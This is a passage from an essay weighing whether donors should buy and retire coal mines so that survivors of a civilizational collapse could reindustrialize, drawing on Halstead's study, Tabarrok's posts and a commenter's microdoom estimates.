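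The comparison leaves out the labor of reaching the coal, which could rule out even that 3%. It also ignores that all of the coal is in one inland basin, while Britain's was spread around. Powder River coal doesn't make coke, and the only federal mines producing coal for steelmaking are three underground ones in Alabama. Settlers in the basin could burn the local coal for heat and steam, but they would probably need charcoal to make iron. Britain burned far more coal after 1850, so matching its first century would only be enough for a society to begin reindustrializing.

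### How much more will people dig?

Global coal demand reached a record 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025. The IEA forecasts a rise to 8.94 billion in 2026, largely because conflict in the Middle East has made gas more expensive, then a slight fall to 8.91 billion in 2027 if gas shipments recover.

Forecasts for the following years show a slow decline in coal demand. Bloomberg's *Coal Demand to Begin Gradual Decline Through 2030, IEA Says* (2025) reported that the IEA expected demand to fall 3% by 2030. That forecast predates the gas crisis, but Evans's *IEA* (Carbon Brief, 2026) reports that the main scenarios in the IEA's latest World Energy Outlook changed little from the year before. Even in the IEA scenario that counts only policies already in force, coal demand starts to fall before 2030. Many of the projections compared in Resources for the Future's *Global Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) also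 show coal demand falling in both Asia and the West.

Mining would continue to deplete coal after demand peaks. If production stayed at 9 billion tonnes a year, the world would mine about 216 billion tonnes from 2027 to 2050, more than the entire Powder River Basin estimate. If production instead fell in a straight line to zero by 2050, the world would still mine about half that amount.

Strict climate policy would leave much more coal in the ground. In 2021, Dan Welsby and three colleagues calculated that 89% of the world's coal reserves would have to stay there for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. The UK Energy Research Centre's summary, *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5°C world* (2021), rounds this to 90%. That is what the target required in 2021, but the world is now on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, and even the IEA's route to 1.5°C by 2100 first overshoots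 to 1.7°C for decades. Meeting the target also wouldn't necessarily protect the easily accessible coal. Companies allowed to burn a tenth of reserves would presumably choose the cheapest tenth, and much of that is near the surface.

At the other extreme, older climate scenarios projected enormous growth in coal use. In one that the UN's climate panel used in 1990, the world burns about seven times as much coal in 2100 as it did in 2014. Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argue that nobody should treat such scenarios as business as usual. In some of them, the world burns several times the known reserves, and rising prices haven't turned more resources into reserves the way the modelers assumed they would. Getting at that much coal would take something like burning seams underground to make gas, which nobody has shown to work for long in deep seams.

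This makes near-total exhaustion of the world's coal resources unlikely. But most of the coal left in the ground as a result would be deep or hard to mine, and so of little use to survivors of a collapse. Shallow seams could be mined out even under quite modest projections of coal use.

### Does the world total matter?

A recovering society would need coal within reach of food, water and transport, so a small deposit near all three might be more useful than a huge remote one. Alaska, the extreme case, has at least 140 billion short tons of identified coal and perhaps 5.5 trillion including undiscovered deposits. But the state is so remote that only one mine operates there, and its coal adds very little to anyone's chance of reindustrializing.

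The Powder River Basin is easier to live in, but it is dry grazing country without a navigable river, and its coal leaves by rail. North Dakota looks more promising. Shaffer and colleagues count 27.2 billion short tons of federal lignite there. The four mines working it are all surface mines, in farming country near the Missouri River. Lignite is wet and low in energy, so people usually burn it close to the mine. Industry would probably have to move to the coal, as it seems to have done in Europe after 1750.

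The old industrial regions had a better combination of coal, farmland and water, but their miners took the best shallow seams first. The USGS total is almost no help in estimating what remains in Appalachia, because few federal lands east of the Mississippi lie over coal. Underground mines typically recover only about half of the coal in the seams they work, and much of the rest is still there, often close to old towns and canals. But many of the old mines are flooded, and removing the coal pillars can bring down the roof.

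If the easy seams in northern England or Pennsylvania are gone, survivors there would have a much harder time than Newcomen's contemporaries did, however much coal lies under Wyoming. Humanity could still recover, because one well-placed coalfield might be enough. The number of places where shallow coal lies near good farmland and water therefore matters more for recovery than the world's total tonnage.

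## Is it worth paying to keep coal in the ground?

If one well-placed coalfield might be enough for survivors, a rich donor could try to buy one and leave it unmined. MacAskill suggested buying a coal mine as a possible longtermist "megaproject", one that could absorb a very large amount of donated money. John Halstead then spent about 50 hours and talked to more than ten experts to find out whether this would work. He concluded in *Should we buy coal mines?* that donors could probably do more good with other projects.

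### A mine for $7.8 million

In Marginal Revolution's *Be Green* (2021), the economist Alex Tabarrok pointed to a West Virginia coal mine on sale for $7.8 million, with reserves of 8 million tons and an output of 10,000 tons a month. Burning a month's output releases about 25,000 tons of carbon dioxide, which would cost $2.5 million to remove from the air at $100 a ton. By this initial estimate, buying the mine and closing it would avoid removal costs equal to the purchase price in about three months.

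Tabarrok was thinking about the climate, not recovery, and he built on work by the economist Bård Harstad. When a group of countries cuts its own demand for fossil fuel, the price falls and other countries burn more. According to Kellogg Insight, Harstad proposes that the group buy foreign deposits instead, starting with those that cost the most to exploit. These are cheap because they earn little. Buying them also leaves other producers with less spare coal to sell when the price rises.

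This order is wrong for recovery, because coal that is expensive for a modern company to dig is often too deep or remote for survivors to reach. The West Virginia mine is also tiny by the standards of an industrial revolution. Its 8 million tons are about half of what Britain mined in a single year around 1800, and the world now mines 8 million tons in about seven hours.

For a few months in 2022, the Future Fund was a plausible buyer of coal mines. The foundation of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the fund in February, with MacAskill among the people running it. The fund planned to give away at least $100 million that year and said it could spend up to $1 billion (Beckstead, Leopold and colleagues, 2022, *Announcing the Future Fund*). Its list of project ideas included making it easy for governments and donors to buy coal mines and retire them, partly because reindustrializing could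 be much harder without fossil fuels. FTX collapsed in November, and MacAskill resigned as an adviser to the fund, Fortune (2022) reported.

### What the asking price leaves out

Halstead found two large costs that the asking price doesn't include. American mine operators must restore the land when they finish, which typically costs about $10,000 an acre, or $30 million for the West Virginia mine. The owner of the coal also earns a royalty on every ton sold, and would want compensation if nobody mined it. Halstead estimated that, with these costs included, a buyer would need more than $100 million for the West Virginia mine, more than $500 million for one of the 30 largest American mines, and more than $6 billion for a 20-year lease on North Antelope Rochelle. Philanthropists worldwide were spending $5 billion to $9 billion a year on all climate projects at the time.

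Halstead's figure for North Antelope Rochelle is probably too high. He put the federal royalty there at up to $330 million a year, or $6.6 billion over 20 years. At his royalty rate of 12% and output of 66 million tons a year, this implies a coal price of about $42 a ton. But the mine produces subbituminous coal, which sold for an average of $14.43 a ton in 2020, according to *The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes*, a 2022 post from the blog Cold Button Issues. At that price, the lost royalties would be about $2.3 billion over 20 years. The mining company would also want compensation for its lost profits, so the total cost would still be billions of dollars.

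Even at Halstead's prices, buying the mines would be good value for the climate if companies would otherwise have mined all the coal. He calculated a cost of $0.20 to $14 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided, far below Tabarrok's $100 for removing it. But some of the money would go to restoring the land, which would make it harder for a collapsed civilization to recover because restoration can bury exposed seams.

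### Who would sell, and would it matter?

A donor can't currently lease American federal coal and leave it unmined, because a leaseholder who doesn't produce commercial quantities within ten years risks losing the lease. This "use it or lose it" rule excludes most of the Powder River Basin. States can choose who gets the coal on their own land, and Australian states own all of that country's coal. The rule doesn't apply to privately owned American coal, but Halstead thought those deals mostly happened out of public view, so an environmentalist would struggle to find them.

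Halstead knew of no case in which a government had let campaigners buy fossil fuels in order to retire them. Greenpeace Sweden tried to bid for a German coalfield and six power plants that the Swedish state company Vattenfall was selling. Scientific American's *Can Greenpeace Own Coal?* valued them at more than €3 billion. Halstead says the German government excluded Greenpeace without giving a reason. In the United States, the federal land agency canceled an oil and gas lease near Arches National Park after the high bidder turned out to be an environmentalist.

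Halstead also doubted that a purchase would achieve much. It helps only if somebody would otherwise have mined the coal, a condition called additionality. A donor who bids against nobody gets a low price, but probably because nobody was going to mine the coal. Competing bids are a sign that the coal would be mined, but they also raise the price. Australia exports about three quarters of its coal, much of it to growing Asian markets, so a purchase there would be more likely to save coal that would otherwise be burned. But Halstead thought a sale very unlikely because Australian voters and politicians care so much about the industry.

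A commenter who seemed to know the coal business accused Halstead of pricing the wrong mines. Tabarrok had recommended buying coal that is too expensive to mine today, and the commenter said a billion tonnes of it might cost only $10 million to $100 million. Suppose coal costs $50 a ton to dig and sells for $25. Its owner pays perhaps $500,000 a year in fees to keep the option of mining it at a profit if the price reaches $75, and a donor could buy that option. Nobody has dug up the land yet, so there is nothing to restore, and the donor could file the required plans each year without ever starting work.

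Halstead replied that buying uneconomic coal is more likely to have no effect, and that a state would soon notice an owner who never meant to mine. The commenter answered that uneconomic coal may later become economic, and suggested hiring real mining executives to make plans while someone else secretly paid for lawsuits to delay those plans. The Cold Button Issues post rejects this sort of scheme, arguing that people trying to help the world shouldn't rely on elaborate deceptions.

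The commenter has a fair point about the climate, since a small payment for a small chance of preventing huge emissions could be a good bet. The argument is less convincing for recovery. Seams that only survivors would want don't need protection. The seams that most need it are thick, shallow and close to transport, and they are unlikely to be cheap because companies want them for the same reasons survivors would.

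American policy has since moved further from what a donor would need. In 2025 President Trump signed an executive order meant to speed up coal leasing, loosen environmental rules and increase exports, Inside Climate News reports. In 2026 the Department of Energy set aside half a billion dollars to refit or restart ten coal-fired power plants. Neither measure lets anyone hold a federal lease without mining it. If the policy succeeds, more coal will be at risk of being mined, so a purchase would make more difference, but the government would be even less willing to sell to someone who wanted to close the mine. So far, companies have shown little interest. The Sierra Club's Wyoming chapter points to failed lease sales in Wyoming and Montana, and American coal output is 56% below its 2008 peak.

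### Five microdooms for $500 billion

One of the comments under Halstead's study tries to put a number on the recovery benefit. Its author, whom another commenter calls Owen, measures it in microdooms. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, which here includes an unrecovered collapse. Owen calls the calculation "pretty scrappy", and it goes like this:

1. There is a 2% chance of a civilizational collapse in the relevant period, and a 5% chance that humanity would never reindustrialize after it. Multiplying these gives 0.1%, or 1,000 microdooms.
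2. Doubling the fossil fuel left for survivors would remove 5% of that risk, or 50 microdooms.
3. On the present course, 5% of mineable fuel stays in the ground. Doubling that means saving another 5% of the total, so each extra 1% is worth 10 microdooms.
4. Coal is half of the fuel that matters, so an extra 1% of the world's coal is worth 5 microdooms.
5. The world's coal reserves are worth about $25 trillion after allowing for the cost of digging them up, so 1% costs $250 billion. Other mines would replace some of the lost coal, so a donor would have to buy twice as much, for $500 billion.

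Five microdooms for $500 billion is 0.01 microdooms per $1 billion. In the notation from premise 6, *p* is 2%, *r*₀ is 95%, and doubling the fuel raises the chance of recovery only to 95.25%.

Owen compares buying mines with government research on clean energy. He guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on this research, and that a budget of about $50 billion would double the rate of progress. Each extra year of progress would end fossil fuel use a year sooner and leave about 1% of fossil fuels in the ground, worth 10 microdooms. This gives 0.2 microdooms per $1 billion, 20 times as much as buying mines. He thinks careful donors could do ten times better again by choosing the right research, but he gives no evidence.

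The answer depends heavily on how much fuel would stay in the ground anyway. Owen's figure of 5% looks low for coal as a whole, given forecasts of falling demand, but it may be closer for the easily accessible seams. If half would stay anyway, doubling that amount would mean saving all the rest, and each extra 1% would matter much less than if only 5% would stay.

| Share of fuel left by default | Value of an extra 1% of coal (microdooms) | Buying mines (microdooms per $1 billion) | Government research (microdooms per $1 billion) |
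|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 5% (Owen's guess) | 5 | 0.01 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.02 |

Research stays 20 times better in every row because it also works by leaving fuel in the ground. Changing the guesses about collapse and recovery doesn't alter that ratio either. Someone who thinks a collapse is ten times as likely would multiply both results by ten. The comparison is therefore more reliable than either figure, and it depends mostly on what each method costs.

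Owen may underestimate how cost-effective it is to buy mines. He guesses that the world uses about 1% of its reserves a year, which for coal is roughly 9 billion tonnes, so his $250 billion works out at about $28 a tonne. Halstead's $6 billion for 20 years of North Antelope Rochelle's output is only about $5 a tonne. At that price, buying mines would avert nearly 0.06 microdooms per $1 billion. Owen also allows that choosing mines cleverly might make a purchase two or three times as effective. With both changes, buying mines would be about as effective as ordinary government research, but still less than a tenth as effective as he expects well-chosen research to be.

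Other changes would make mines look like a worse investment. Another commenter thought Owen had overestimated how much less coal people would burn, because coal is only part of the cost of coal-fired electricity and a higher coal price wouldn't reduce its use much. The commenter also doubted that much of the coal would have been mined without the plan. Owen agreed, and was tempted to call the plan "robustly a bad idea". He estimated that it was more than a thousand times worse than the projects he was excited about.

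The 2% chance of collapse also depends on a view about artificial intelligence. Owen counts only collapses at least 50 years away, since plenty of coal would remain before then. He also excludes any that come after AI transforms the world, because he presumes people would then have better ways to protect civilization. Most of the benefit therefore comes in futures where human-level AI is very far off. Someone who expects it within a few decades should use a number well below 2%.

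### Other ways to help survivors

Waiting might be the cheapest option. One commenter noted that if the coal industry keeps shrinking, mines will be cheaper later, and many may close without anyone buying them. But companies may mine the best shallow seams before then. Tabarrok had earlier suggested a compromise in Marginal Revolution's *Buy (or Rent) Coal! The Coasean Climate Change Policy* (2019), paying owners to delay mining for, say, ten years. If demand falls enough during the delay, the coal may stay in the ground permanently for a fraction of the purchase price.

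Governments can make coal less valuable instead of buying it. According to a Swedish commenter, environmentalists wanted Sweden to keep the Vattenfall mines and leave the coal in the ground, but the government sold them and pushed for a higher carbon price in the European Union. Burning coal then became more expensive, and the value of the mines plummeted.

A stockpile would avoid some of the problems with mines. The Cold Button Issues post proposes that the US government buy coal and store it, as it already does with oil. Buying all the coal the US mined in 2020, about 535 million short tons, would have cost roughly $17 billion at the mine. Miners would keep their jobs, and survivors without draglines could use the coal because it would already be dug. Five or six years of buying at that rate would cost around $90 billion before storage and match all the coal Britain mined between 1750 and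 1850. A far smaller stockpile could get the first few ironworks and engines running.

But buying coal on the open market raises its price and encourages companies to dig more, so the reserve would use up some of the coal it was meant to protect. Large heaps can also catch fire. A commenter under Halstead's study suggested putting the coal near water, which would solve the transport problem with Wyoming's coal. Heaps would still be easier to waste than coal underground, though. They would have to survive for centuries, including the first cold winters after a collapse, when people would want to burn them for warmth.

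Preserving knowledge would cost much less. *Create and distribute civilizational restart manuals*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests first sending printed parts of Wikipedia and ten important books to 100 places likely to survive a catastrophe, possibly including New Zealand, nuclear bunkers and submarines. A thousand books would probably cost less than restoring a few acres of mined land. They could reduce the amount of fuel survivors needed, though not replace it, by explaining how to build an efficient engine or run a furnace on charcoal. Nobody in the debate over coal mines estimated how many microdooms such manuals would avert, so their only clear advantage is that they would cost so little to try.

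### Costs now and warming later

Buying a mine to close it compensates the owner, but not the other people who lose from the closure. About 50,000 Americans worked in coal mining in 2022. Many mines also supply particular power stations under long contracts, so a sudden closure could threaten a town's electricity as well as its jobs. Halstead noted that donors could pay to help affected communities, which would add to the cost. In poorer countries, more expensive coal could raise electricity prices for people who already use little power.

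Coal also harms many of the people who rely on it. Tabarrok's 2019 post cites estimates that air pollution, a substantial part of it from coal, causes some 1.2 million early deaths a year in India. Replacing coal with clean energy could leave people there better off even if no collapse comes. Restricting coal without a replacement is much harder to defend if the only benefit is helping a collapsed civilization recover, since by Owen's numbers saving 1% of the world's coal lowers the risk of catastrophe by five in a million.

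In *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth*, the philosopher Rupert Read and a co-author object that MacAskill wants survivors to have another fossil-fueled industrial revolution, which would "repeat the pattern" that led to collapse. This gets his scenario wrong, because he has in mind a collapse caused by something other than fossil fuels, such as a war. But a society that rebuilt on coal could still warm the planet.

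How much a recovering civilization's coal use affected the climate would depend on when it stopped. All the coal Britain mined from 1750 to 1850 would release about 6.5 billion tons of carbon dioxide at Tabarrok's rate of 2.5 tons per ton of coal, which is only a few months' worth of today's emissions from coal. Using coal to start industrializing would therefore have little effect on the climate, but going on to burn it on today's scale would have a large one. Survivors need enough shallow coal to last until they can build turbines and generators, and leaving them hundreds of billions of tonnes more would make it easier to delay switching away from coal.
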